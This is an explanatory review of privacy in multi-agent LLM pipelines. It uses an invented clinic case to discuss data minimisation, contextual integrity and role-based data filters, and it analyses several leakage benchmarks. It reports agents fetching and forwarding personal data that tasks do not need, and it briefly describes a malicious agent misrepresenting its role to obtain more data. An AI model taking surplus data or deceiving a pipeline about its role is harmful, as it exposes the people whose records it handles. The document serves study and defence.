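# What user data AI agents in a shared pipeline need, and who should decide

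## Agents, shared data and the question of need

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which returns one reply and stops, an agent receives a goal, selects an action such as a database query, gets the result back as new input, and repeats this until the task is complete. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) trace the privacy problems of such systems to four capabilities: calling tools, storing information in memory, planning intermediate steps that the user never sees, and exchanging messages with other agents.

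Developers often split one job among several agents in a pipeline, where each agent does its part and passes its output along. An orchestrator, which can be another agent or an ordinary program, divides the job, hands out the parts and collects the results. Each agent has a role description, a short summary of its responsibilities. The developer, the operator or the agent itself may write it.

When a job concerns a person, the agents working on it have to share some of that person's data. Working out which data each agent needs is harder than it looks, because "need" has several meanings and the most detailed account of an agent's work often comes from the agent or whoever built it.

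### A clinic with three agents

*Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests a method of filtering patient data on a team of three medical agents. A diagnosis agent analyses symptoms, medical history and test results and makes a provisional diagnosis. A treatment agent combines clinical guidelines with "patient-specific data" to recommend a therapy. A medication agent uses the other two agents' conclusions to choose the drug and dose.

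Suppose an orchestrator assigns this team a patient with a urinary infection. Her invented record has eight fields, compared with eleven in the study's profiles.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Joan Marsh |
| Date of birth | 4 March 1961 |
| Home address | 12 Mill Lane |
| Insurance number | a nine-digit identifier |
| Symptoms | fever, pain on urinating |
| Medical history | chronic kidney disease; treatment for depression in 2015 |
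| Test results | bacteria in the urine culture |
| Allergies | penicillin |

The diagnosis agent clearly has no use for the insurance number, and the medication agent cannot work safely without knowing the patient's allergies. Other fields are less clear. A dose can depend on the patient's age, though not on the exact day of birth. None of the three agents seems to need the home address unless the clinic offers to deliver the medicine. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that a filter cannot always infer a need from the task. The role descriptions are of limited help because "patient-specific data", read literally, covers all eight fields.

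### The routes that data takes

The orchestrator starts by placing some or all of the record in a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. The diagnosis agent then calls a tool, the clinic's record system. The arguments of that call, which specify whose record and which fields to fetch, already send data out of the agent. The tool's result is added to the agent's context, the text it works from, and may contain more than the task requires, either because the agent requested too much or because the tool returns whole records. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a single vital sign but also fetches the patient's national ID and home address.

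Next, the diagnosis agent sends a message to the treatment agent. The surrounding software writes these steps to a log, which engineers use to find faults. Any agent may also save a note to shared memory, where another agent can read it later in the same job or in a different job a month later.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) list seven channels, adding the final output and generated files but giving prompts no separate entry. The patient normally sees only the final output, which can look fine even when agents share too much data with each other. In an audit of healthcare workflows, they found a scheduling agent that returned an unobjectionable appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. The software frameworks they reviewed did little to prevent this. In CrewAI, messages between agents carried the full task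 context, and in MetaGPT every agent could read every role's messages.

Listing, before the job starts, everything each agent will read works for a record of eight fields but less well for an agent that searches a large document store. The model chooses its queries as it goes, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which documents the agent will access.

### Reading, passing on and keeping

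People often say an agent "has access" to data without distinguishing between permission to read it, to pass it on and to keep it.

The distinction is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described control over information after its release as a separate level of protection, which they called "putting strings on information". In their example, a tax adviser needs to see a taxpayer's income figures but must not give them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. When the recipient is a program, they call this confinement. The program may read the data, but the system prevents the program from releasing it. They added that computer systems with such controls were rare and the mechanisms incomplete.

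In the clinic, the diagnosis agent has good reason to read the medical history, since chronic kidney disease may explain some of what it finds. That does not by itself justify copying the history into a message, which would give more recipients access to it. Nor does it justify putting the record of depression from 2015 in shared memory, where it would stay without a time limit and an agent that books eye tests could come across it next year.

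An agent can also disclose a fact that it has inferred and that appears nowhere in the record. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that has information on why a user is unavailable and works with a coordinator that needs only one possible meeting time. If the agent sends the user's full pattern of availability, the pattern may reveal the reason even after someone has deleted the word "medical". They conclude that permission to inspect a record does not extend to every fact derived from it. They therefore attach separate terms to each released item, covering who receives it, how long it lasts, whether it may be forwarded and whether an agent may write it to memory.

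Keeping data gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks like a technical detail. *PIA* (2026), which describes an agent that turns health conversations into records, does treat it as a separate decision. On each turn, a model decides whether to look up the user's past data and, independently, whether to keep anything new. When in doubt, it keeps the information. *Remembering Through Change* (2026), on a memory system for agents, has a similar instruction to write a fact by default. Both give the same reason, that a missed fact is lost for good while a duplicate does little harm. This is sound engineering if the aim is good recall, but it leaves out how the user may be harmed when a system holds a fact for years.

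Reading user data carries a risk even if the agent does nothing else with it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single careless action or attack could leak surplus data in an agent's context, so they judge an agent by what it acquires as well as what it discloses.

### Three standards for the same flow

Three ideas dominate discussions of what an agent should receive. They overlap enough that writers sometimes use them interchangeably, which is a mistake.

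Data minimisation is the rule that a system should collect, retain and disclose no more data than a stated purpose requires. El Yagoubi and colleagues stress that it differs from confidentiality, which keeps outsiders away from data, because it limits sharing even among insiders who trust each other. They define the rule so that a program can check it. Let *V* be the set of sensitive fields in a record, and let the allowed set *A* be the subset of *V* that the task requires. A leak occurs when content from any field in *V* but outside *A* appears in any channel. The allowed set can vary by channel, so that a name may appear in a message between agents but not in a saved file.

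This leaves open how to decide which fields belong in *A*. Zhang and colleagues count an item as necessary only if the agent cannot complete the task correctly without it. They accept that a task may have more than one valid minimum set of items. The clinic's medication agent may select penicillin if it lacks the patient's allergies, but removing the insurance number does not change the prescription.

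Least privilege is a principle from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and gave the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example. The principle covers a program's standing permissions (which files it can open, which tools it can call), and its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. They pair it with a principle about defaults, under which a program has no access until someone gives a reason why it should.

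Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Describing a flow takes five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
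- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as symptoms or salary;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves.

Transmission principles, the least familiar of these, include consent, "in confidence", "required by law" and "with notice". Nissenbaum cites a rule from American health privacy law as a norm with all five parts: a provider may disclose a patient's psychotherapy notes to that patient only with the prior approval of the patient's psychiatrist. Disclosing the same notes to someone else, or without that approval, would be a different flow.

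A description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous, and Nissenbaum reports survey experiments in which people filled such gaps in different ways. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) documents research on language models that uses only three of the parameters and some that mentions none. A simple safeguard is to use the sentence pattern in *Context Reasoner* (2025), in which a sender transmits a subject's information to a recipient under a transmission principle.

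*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives three possible results of comparing a flow with the norms: the flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it. In the last two cases, the practice needs further evaluation before it can be condemned. That evaluation weighs the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. Healthcare, for instance, exists to treat illness, and patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors.

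In one data flow at the clinic, the diagnosis agent sends the treatment agent Joan Marsh's whole medical history, in confidence, so that it can treat her infection.

The diagnosis agent's permissions satisfy least privilege. It has to open the history to do its work, and it has to be able to send messages to the treatment agent. A stricter designer could require a separate permission to send this particular field, but the system would then have to be able to detect what a message contains.

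Under data minimisation, only part of the message should be passed on. Chronic kidney disease is relevant to the choice and dose of an antibiotic, but on the facts given the depression is not.

Under contextual integrity, the whole message is probably fine. Clinicians who treat the same patient ordinarily share her history in confidence, and Nissenbaum rejects the view that privacy consists in secrecy or in minimising data. This assumes that the treatment agent counts as a member of the care team. If an outside company runs the agent and stores its inputs, there may be no settled norm to apply. If Marsh disclosed her depression on condition that it stay with her own doctor, passing it on is a breach on its face, even if her treatment turns out to depend on it.

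So whether data is necessary is a separate question from whether it flows appropriately. This is partly because the five parameters don't include what the recipient does with the information. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has proposed adding use as a sixth, and says she is increasingly persuaded. That would bring the theory closer to minimisation, which requires a purpose to judge what data is necessary.

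Benchmarks for agents tend to blur the difference. El Yagoubi and colleagues base their definition of leakage on contextual integrity but then count fields outside a list of necessary ones. In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the theory. They break a workflow into single transfers and label each with all five parameters, but they also sort data into essential and non-essential. For an agent that checks which meetings a sick user will miss, the meeting times are essential and a fertility consultation on the same calendar is not. A list of necessary fields is far easier to check than a social norm, but relying on one means that these benchmarks score some transfers as violations even though they would be considered normal between two doctors.

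Norms are also harder to apply to general-purpose models. Older systems served one application, so a designer could define the context once. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that when one model handles both grammar questions and medical advice, designers are encouraged to use a single privacy scheme for every use, and that no such scheme can work. A pipeline with fixed roles, like the clinic's, restores some of the missing context, but an assistant that assembles new agents for every request doesn't.

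### Need, authority, enforcement and trust

In Shi and colleagues' own solution for the clinic, each agent sends a description of itself to a filtering agent, a model that sits between the data and the other agents. The filtering agent compares the description with the fields of the record and forwards those that match. This procedure raises almost every difficulty in the subject.

It assumes that someone can say what each agent needs. In the study, a language model proposed which agents could see each field, and the paper acknowledges that in practice the right labels may depend on what users prefer.

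Judging what data an agent needs also requires someone with the authority to decide. El Yagoubi and colleagues had two professionals from the relevant field, such as a healthcare compliance officer, rate every item for necessity. Xu and colleagues leave the decision to the application or its policy authority, and expressly not to the agent that will receive the data. Shi and colleagues ask the user in doubtful cases, such as the home address. Data protection law has its own rules on who is responsible for the result.

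Once someone decides which user data each agent needs, that decision has to be enforced. An instruction in a prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. A separate program that checks every message and every write to memory works even when the model ignores its instructions, but it can check only the channels that pass through it.

Finally, an agent's description of its own role may be false. Shi and colleagues warn that a malicious agent may pose as a summariser, because the summariser sits at the end of the pipeline and receives more data than the other agents. In the clinic, the medication agent is in roughly that position. Shi and colleagues' design filters the data such an agent receives, but the filter relies on the agent's own account of its role.

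## How much data agents take and pass on

Without a filter, an agent decides which data to fetch and which to forward. Several research groups have measured how much data agents take and pass on during ordinary tasks with no attacker present. The rates they report are high, although the most striking one is less certain than it looks.

### What agents fetch

Zhang and colleagues built their PrivacyPeek benchmark from 1,182 cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and retail. In each case, an agent receives a routine request, eight tools for finding, reading and sending data, and at most six steps. The records are synthetic, but the tool calls actually run. Before testing any model, the researchers identified the smallest set of data needed for each task and checked that the tools could supply it without extras, so an agent gets extra data only if it requests it.

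Each case tests one of seven ways of taking too much:

| Behaviour | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Opening an irrelevant file with an ordinary name | While checking a patient's glucose, the agent opens a staff roster and learns why a doctor is on sick leave |
| Opening an irrelevant file with a sensitive name | For the same kind of request, it opens a file of passwords and keys |
| Opening another version of the right file | Asked for a loan report in Word, it also opens the spreadsheet, which reveals an offshore fund |
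| Reading outside the time period | Asked for today's vital signs, it loads the full history |
| Requesting too many fields | Asked for two laboratory values, it requests the whole patient record |
| Opening a source marked confidential | While reviewing a legal case, it opens the judge's notes despite a warning in the file details |
| Collecting evidence for a sensitive inference | Asked for a loyalty balance, it retrieves purchases that suggest the customer is pregnant |

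The main measure is the exposure rate, the share of cases in which a tool returned at least one listed item of personal data that the task did not need. It ranged from 6.77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are useful mainly for comparing models. They do not estimate how often agents overreach in everyday work, because the researchers made unneeded personal data available in every case, and a real office folder might contain less of it or much more.

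Models that completed more tasks also tended to take more data. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between task completion and data taken was 0.818, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This could be partly because weak models fail or refuse tasks before taking any data. When Zhang and colleagues counted only completed tasks, Llama's rate rose to just 7.61% and Claude Sonnet 4's to 53.91%, so failures and refusals explain little of the gap.

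A more likely reason is that stronger models search more widely and follow up more of what they find, though the study does not test this. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to check the status of a single customer's loan application. It answered the question, but its full-text search also brought up other applicants, including a man whose immigration status was unclear.

The correlation is based on only ten models, and it does not hold within every family. Exposure rises with task completion among the three Llama models and among the three Qwen models, but the reverse is true of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 completed 85.70% of tasks and took surplus data in 20.56% of cases, while GPT-4.1 completed slightly fewer tasks and took surplus data in 27.75% of cases.

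GPT-5.1 also disclosed less after each task, when the researchers switched off the tools and asked the agent about the sensitive item. It disclosed the item in 25.38% of cases, compared with 57.53% for Claude Sonnet 4, which had completed almost the same share of tasks. Agents evidently don't need this much data to do the tasks well, and the developer's training probably makes a difference. But GPT-5.1 withheld the item throughout in only 18.5% of the cases where it had taken surplus data.

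Asking models to limit the data they took helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues gave five of the models a system prompt that listed protected categories, such as health and financial records. Exposure fell by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points but stayed above half its original rate in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still took surplus data in 36.47% of cases.

### What agents send through tools

Agents often pass on more data than a task needs. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced data from tools that read a user's information to tools that send it to third parties in *AgentRaft*. In their leading example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, and the agent emails the card number and security code along with the date.

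To test this at scale, the researchers built four agents, all running GPT-5.1, with 121 functions between them. The 6,675 tools mentioned in the paper's abstract are the marketplace sample from which they derived this test environment. They mapped 608 routes from a reading function to a sending function and generated about five requests for each route. Each request specified exactly which data to send.

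Under their definition, data retrieved from the source is over-exposed if the agent sends it to a tool even though the user didn't ask it to and the tool doesn't strictly need the data for the task. A panel of three language models voted on which data the tool needed. In a manual check of 400 requests, 97.48% of the fields that the panel flagged were indeed surplus.

The agents sent surplus data in 1,158 of 3,035 requests (38.15%), and at least once on 57.07% of the routes. In those 1,158 requests, 65.42% of the fields sent were over-exposed. The paper's conclusion gives this last figure without saying that it excludes requests in which the agent sent nothing extra.

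The first two figures together show that over-exposure must cluster on certain routes. If it occurred at random in 38% of requests, about 91% of routes would have shown it at least once in five attempts, but only 57% did. On those routes, the agent sent too much in roughly two requests out of three. The model was the same throughout, so the difference between routes must come largely from the tools and the data that passed through them. Lin and colleagues also partly blame tools that return whole records whatever the task.

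*PrivacyFlow* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks, reports that most leaks occur on steps where the agent does its job but tells the recipients more than they are authorised to know. Checking only whether the task succeeded would not reveal these leaks.

### What agents tell each other

For their AgentLeak benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. They ran the scenarios on five models and obtained 4,979 usable traces. Each trace is a complete record of the same job done twice, once by a single agent and once by a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent.

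| Where sensitive data leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | 43.2% of traces | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | none exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | none exists | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pair of agents leaked less to the user than the single agent did, but El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that working in pairs raises total exposure 1.6-fold. They concede that the coordinator received a more structured prompt, which may by itself have made the final output less wordy. The comparison also favours the single agent because it omits tool calls and logs, which single agents produce too. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put sensitive data into tool inputs 62% to 86% of the time.

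In 41.7% of traces, the final output leaked nothing, but a message or a memory entry did. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that an output check would miss, but it is a share of all traces. An output check would miss about 60% of the traces with a leak, so the case against checking only outputs is stronger than the paper suggests.

Leak rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data through messages in 28.1% of its traces and through final outputs in 3.3%, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large. Healthcare had the highest leak rate for messages, at 87.1%.

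### How far to trust the 68.8% figure

The headline rate depends on what counts as a leak, which the paper defines in two conflicting ways. Its formal definition exempts any field in the allowed set, meaning the few fields the task requires, but its table of working definitions treats all protected data as unauthorised in internal channels.

Suppose the clinic's diagnosis agent tells the treatment agent that Joan Marsh has chronic kidney disease, which the treatment agent needs to know. The table's rule counts this as a leak, although the formal definition does not. If the table's rule produced the 68.8%, the figure measures how often agents mention any protected data to each other, and the share of traces that broke data minimisation would be lower. The published results don't show how much lower, because the software recorded whether a channel leaked but not which fields leaked.

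Other figures in the paper give conflicting evidence about whether the allowed set applied. The low rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that it did. Otherwise, Claude's agents would have had to coordinate in 72% of traces without mentioning any protected field, even those the task needed.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested a filter that masked only fields outside the allowed set. Without it, internal channels leaked in 31.5% of runs, less than half the headline rate. The filter cut this to 2.4% and lowered task success by 4.7 percentage points. Separate tests of four widely used agent frameworks gave leak rates of 28% to 35% for messages.

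Attacks can't explain the gap between those framework tests and the headline figure. In the paper's scenarios without an attack, messages leaked in 69.3% of traces, slightly more than the overall rate. The paper attributes the gap to attacks because half of its 1,000 scenarios include an attacker and the framework tests had none, but the cause must be something else, such as the tasks, the software or the counting rule.

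Even the ranking of channels by leak rate varies somewhat. In a set of attack-free scenarios chosen to strain defences, final outputs leaked in 48% of cases and internal channels in 31%.

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reused 485 of the scenarios as an outside check. They tracked one field outside the allowed set in each scenario, so passing on permitted data no longer counted as a leak. The field's value still appeared in at least one of seven channels in 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios.

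Differences in the set-up weaken this apparent confirmation of the headline finding. Runs lasted up to 20 turns, and a fixed script supplied the tool inputs and results. When Ogundoyin and Ikram counted only what the agents themselves wrote, they found the value disclosed in about 35% of runs. More than half of the turns that disclosed it were scripted requests for confirmation.

Two of the study's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the value reached an unauthorised recipient in at least 84% of scenarios, but that 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios had an unauthorised disclosure. By the study's definitions, the first share should not exceed the second.

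With no filter, the models in these two studies passed on data unnecessary for the task in roughly a third to two-thirds of runs. Even a third would be a serious problem for a clinic.

### More agents, more recipients

Under both of El Yagoubi and colleagues' rules, the allowed fields depend on the task and channel, not on who receives the data, so a field that one agent may see counts as permitted for any agent on that channel. Ogundoyin and Ikram criticise this approach and measure what happens when the same job involves more agents than the original two.

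Without an attacker, the forbidden value reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3% of scenarios when a coordinator directed six workers, and in 49.9% when seven agents were arranged in a two-level hierarchy. The number of scenarios with any leak hardly changed, so adding agents mainly meant that more agents received values that would have leaked anyway.

How the agents were connected affected leakage more than how many there were. When every agent could message every other, the leakage rate was 45.6% with four agents and 44.7% with ten. The choice of framework had a far larger effect. Leakage varied 150-fold between frameworks when the agents were connected in the same way.

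Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for leaks in which an agent infers a withheld value from other content. They examined about 179,000 instances and pairs and confirmed no such leaks. On these tasks, the leaks came from agents stating values outright, although other tasks may allow more inference.

### Longer conversations and the example of peers

Agents also disclose more the longer they talk. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the memories of an invented person and paired the agents for 4,410 dialogues, such as conversations with a landlord or a psychiatrist. Extending the dialogue from one turn to six raised leakage up to threefold.

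Senders that shared more of what the task required also shared more of what they should have withheld. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, shared about 46% of the necessary details and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared about 25% and 0.8%. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a link between capability and leakage, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues found. How much a model shares overall seems at least as good an explanation, because sharing more raises both measures and smaller models often leaked more than larger ones.

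Agents may also copy each other. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a discussion site like Reddit where only agents post. The 2,533 agents ran on three versions of GPT-5, and each had a private profile with about 97 details of an invented person's life. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies, and a language model checked each one for private information.

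Priyanshu and colleagues found that a reply disclosed something sensitive 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. They call this effect contagion. The difference is eightfold, although their paper's introduction gives a factor of 5.1.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of imitation from that of topic. Disclosure rates ranged from under 2% in technical communities to over 16% in the introductions community, where people are supposed to talk about themselves. Neighbouring replies come from the same community, so they would tend to match in disclosure even if no agent influenced another.

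A rough calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that about 5% of replies are in communities with a 16% disclosure rate, the rest are in communities with a 1% rate, and agents ignore each other completely. The overall rate would be 1.8%, as in the study. The rate would be about 8% after a reply that discloses something and about 1.6% after one that discloses nothing, a nearly fivefold difference from topic alone. Agents may well still imitate each other to some extent, but the eightfold figure probably overstates how much.

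A second experiment could have settled the matter. Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents in frozen copies of the site and varied the number of planted posts that disclosed private details. But they report the results by model, run length and instructions, not by the number of planted posts.

In the experiment, telling agents to keep details private cut the number of posts that leaked them from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

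Agents in a pipeline read each other's messages before writing their own, as on a discussion site. If agents imitate what they read, one message that contains a full patient record could lead them to include similar detail in later messages.

### Models of 2026

The five models El Yagoubi and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and the newest ones Zhang and colleagues tested are from 2025. Newer models might handle user data better. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark based on contextual integrity, provides figures for more recent models, each running inside a particular agent framework.

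| Framework and model | Task success | Leakage rate | Leakage rate over repeated runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the tasks and the definition of a leak are different, but they do show that agents still leak data after several generations of models. All five combinations complete nearly every task, yet the worst leaks more than twice as often as the best, which is some evidence against the idea that more capable agents leak more. Claude Opus 5 leaks noticeably less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, so the leak rate depends partly on the surrounding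 software.

The last column shows the percentage of tasks that leaked in at least one of the repeated runs, which is between 9 and 19 percentage points higher than the rate before repetition. This column matters most to anyone who runs such a system, because an agent that doesn't leak in a test may still leak the next time it does the same job, and a clinic's agents do the same jobs every day.

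## Matching role descriptions to data fields

Agents told to be careful take and pass on less surplus data, but still a good deal of it. Another approach is to have a separate model decide what each agent may see before it sees anything. Shi and colleagues built such a system, Embedded Privacy-Enhancing Agents, in March 2025. It bases each agent's access on a description of the agent's role.

### How the filter works

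A filtering agent runs on a server that all parties trust, and it holds the complete user profile. The agents that do the job, such as the clinic's diagnosis, treatment and medication agents, have to get their data from it. A job goes through four steps:

1. Each working agent receives the task and a prompt that assigns its role.
2. Each working agent sends the filtering agent a description of its responsibilities.
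3. The filtering agent compares every description with the fields of the profile and sends each agent the fields that match its role.
4. When a working agent produces an intermediate answer, the answer goes to the filtering agent, which takes out anything the next agent shouldn't have and forwards the rest.

The third step has a simple form in symbols. Let *F* be the set of fields in a user's profile and *Role*ᵢ the description that agent *i* has sent. Agent *i* then receives

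*M*ᵢ = { *f* ∈ *F* : *Role*ᵢ ~ *f* }

where ~ means "matches". All other fields stay on the server. *M*ᵢ is the filter's estimate of the allowed set for one particular agent, so the rule takes account of who receives the data, which the allowed sets in AgentLeak did not.

The rule is hard to apply because Shi and colleagues give no test for a match, which they write as ~. The filtering agent is a general-purpose language model that reads the description and the fields and decides whether they match. The rule also leaves out the task, so an agent with a given role should receive the same fields whatever the task is.

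The fourth step exists because agents also reveal data in their answers. In one test run without the filter, the last agent in the chain disclosed the user's name and cholesterol level.

### The rule applied to the clinic

Only one of the clinic's three role descriptions, the diagnosis agent's, lists particular data. The treatment agent's description refers to "patient-specific data", which could mean any field, and the medication agent's mentions no patient data. The results for Joan Marsh's eight fields therefore differ considerably depending on how the filter interprets the descriptions.

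| Agent | Fields that match the words of the role | Data that a clinician would probably send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | symptoms, medical history, test results | the same, plus age |
| Treatment | all eight | symptoms, kidney disease, test results, allergies, age |
| Medication | none | kidney disease, test results, allergies, age |

Under a literal reading of the role descriptions, the treatment agent gets Marsh's home address and insurance number, but the medication agent doesn't get the record of her penicillin allergy. A good filter would do better, because its model learned in training that safe prescribing depends on allergies and kidney function. The role description contributes little. Two filters could send different fields for the same description, and an auditor with only the description couldn't tell which was right.

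The right-hand column also contains items that are only parts of fields. Age is part of the information in the date of birth, and kidney disease is one of two entries in the medical history. The rule applies to whole fields, so an agent that needs to know about the kidney disease also learns about the depression in 2015. Shi and colleagues' filter can make a field less precise as well as remove it, which would turn 4 March 1961 into "65", but the matching rule doesn't determine when the filter should make a field less precise.

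*PrivMeSA* (2026), a medical system that consults specialist agents, deals with this through explicit instructions. The model that writes to the specialists must give an age range instead of an exact age and describe abnormal vital signs in words. It must never send registration data such as the patient's name, address or employer, even if a specialist asks. It must also take into account what earlier messages disclosed about the same patient, because details that are harmless individually can identify someone when combined, a risk that checking each field separately would miss.

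Intermediate answers are harder to filter than the profile. The diagnosis agent might write that a 65-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of depression has a urinary infection. The filter has to find the unneeded details within the sentence and remove them without changing the meaning of the rest.

### The experiment

Shi and colleagues had no real profiles, so they used OpenAI's o1 model to generate 25. The tests covered medicine and finance. In finance, one agent collected market data, one assessed risk and one executed trades. o1 also drafted the questions, other models answered them for comparison, and people reviewed the results. The experiment used 21,750 samples on six models (five according to the running text). The main tests had three working agents and one filtering agent.

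Utility is the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the team answered correctly. To measure privacy, the researchers asked an agent about a field its role did not entitle it to see, and counted refusals. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option was "Refuse to answer". In the open version, the agent had to reply with a set refusal, word for word.

These are the scores for the best and worst models, without the filter and then with it:

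| Model and field | Utility | Privacy, multiple choice | Privacy, open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, finance | 95.12% → 96.61% | 15.89% → 97.62% | 23.53% → 96.31% |
| o1, medicine | 89.83% → 91.89% | 14.57% → 95.43% | 14.73% → 95.84% |
| Gemini 1.5, finance | 60.78% → 61.16% | 11.68% → 55.69% | 11.23% → 56.47% |
| Gemini 1.5, medicine | 59.22% → 58.76% | 8.23% → 56.49% | 5.61% → 58.54% |

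Without the filter, even the best team refused fewer than a quarter of the questions it should have. With it, the o1 team refused nearly all of them, and utility hardly changed for any model.

In the main tests, the same model ran the filter and the working agents. To separate their effects, Shi and colleagues kept o1 in the working agents and put Gemini 1.5 in the filter. The privacy score fell from 97.62% to 58.67%. A team that ran entirely on Gemini 1.5 scored 55.69%, so changing the filter alone accounts for about 93% of the difference between the best team and the worst. With a strong filter, teams of weaker agents still scored well. Adding more filtering agents raised the privacy score by up to 6.29 points when they ran on Gemini 1.5, but tended to lower it when they ran on Claude 3.5. A clinic that can afford only one good model should probably use it for the filter.

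### What the scores measure

A refusal is weak evidence that the filter withheld something. An agent may receive a forbidden field and decline to discuss it, which counts as a success even though the data is now in its context. Shi and colleagues made this more likely by instructing the diagnosis agent to refuse whenever it lacked permission or held sensitive data that it had no explicit right to use. Some of the 97.62% may therefore reflect agents following instructions to refuse, not the filter withholding data.

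The score can also be too low. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier filter and measured refusal and withholding separately. While an attacker was trying to extract the data, the filter kept the forbidden field from the agent in 90% of cases on average, but the agent chose "Refuse to answer" in only 47%. Otherwise it tended to pick one of the other options, and sometimes guessed correctly. A score based on refusals alone would therefore be about half the rate at which the filter withheld the field.

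Changing only the filter's model avoids part of this problem. The working agents stayed the same and were presumably just as inclined to refuse, but the score still fell by 39 points, so the filter clearly matters. Shi and colleagues could have counted the forbidden fields it let through by comparing what it sent with their list of who may see what, but that number is unknown.

That list, which a language model wrote and other models and people checked, is too generous in at least one case. In the finance tests, it lets the market data agent see the client's investment goals. The agent's role is to collect market data and report on changing conditions, and its description doesn't mention the client. o1's reasoning was that the agent could then select data to suit the client's goals. That would be useful, but data minimisation allows only necessary data, and the agent could report on the market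 without knowing those goals. A filter that follows such a list will score well on privacy even when it shares more data than the job requires.

Since o1 supplied the reasoning for these labels and was also the best filter, part of its score may come from matching its own reasoning. AirGapAgent has the same overlap. Gemini Ultra generated the labels and then achieved the highest utility, which Bagdasarian and colleagues call unsurprising. The labels were stable, and only one of the 208 ever changed when they generated the full set 25 times. But a stable label can still be odd. Gemini labeled holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview, on the grounds that the employer might need to plan shifts.

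The filter may also have had access to the labels, since each profile entry stored its label alongside its value. Shi and colleagues describe the filter in one place as matching roles to fields, and in another as removing fields that lack the right label. If the second description is accurate, the experiment tested whether a model can follow existing labels, but not the harder task of deriving them from role descriptions.

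The utility scores have a smaller weakness, because the multiple-choice questions covered only six of a profile's eleven fields. A filter that wrongly withheld one of the other five might not score any lower. The researchers also assigned every role themselves, so all the descriptions were honest, and the results can't show what happens when an agent misstates its job.

Finally, the filter itself receives the full profile and all intermediate answers, and at the start of each round its memory combines the memories of all the agents. Anyone who breaks into it gets all of this data at once. In the clinic, the number of agents that hold Marsh's whole record falls from three to one. That is a real gain if different companies run the three agents, but a much smaller one if a single provider's model powers all of them, including the filter.

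The matching step could work with less access. A model could compare roles with field names, and an ordinary program could then fetch the values. Filtering the intermediate answers, however, requires a model that reads them.

### Personal details in running text

*SRPG* (Guo and Li, 2025) tests role matching on text that mixes personal details with useful content. Guo and Li inserted invented names, addresses, phone numbers and schools into 2,262 student messages from a set of maths tutoring dialogues. To illustrate the difficulty, they describe a pupil who lives in Haidian District and asks for the distance from Haidian to Chaoyang. The place name is both a personal detail and part of the problem.

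Guo and Li's version of Shi and colleagues' filter did not protect personal details. Attempts to recover them succeeded at a rate of 0.3846, compared with 0.3333 without a filter. A filter that only removes text can't create leaks, so the increase is probably noise or a side effect of how they adapted the method. The filter also kept every number and quantity that the maths needed. Guo and Li conclude that it often leaves dialogue unchanged.

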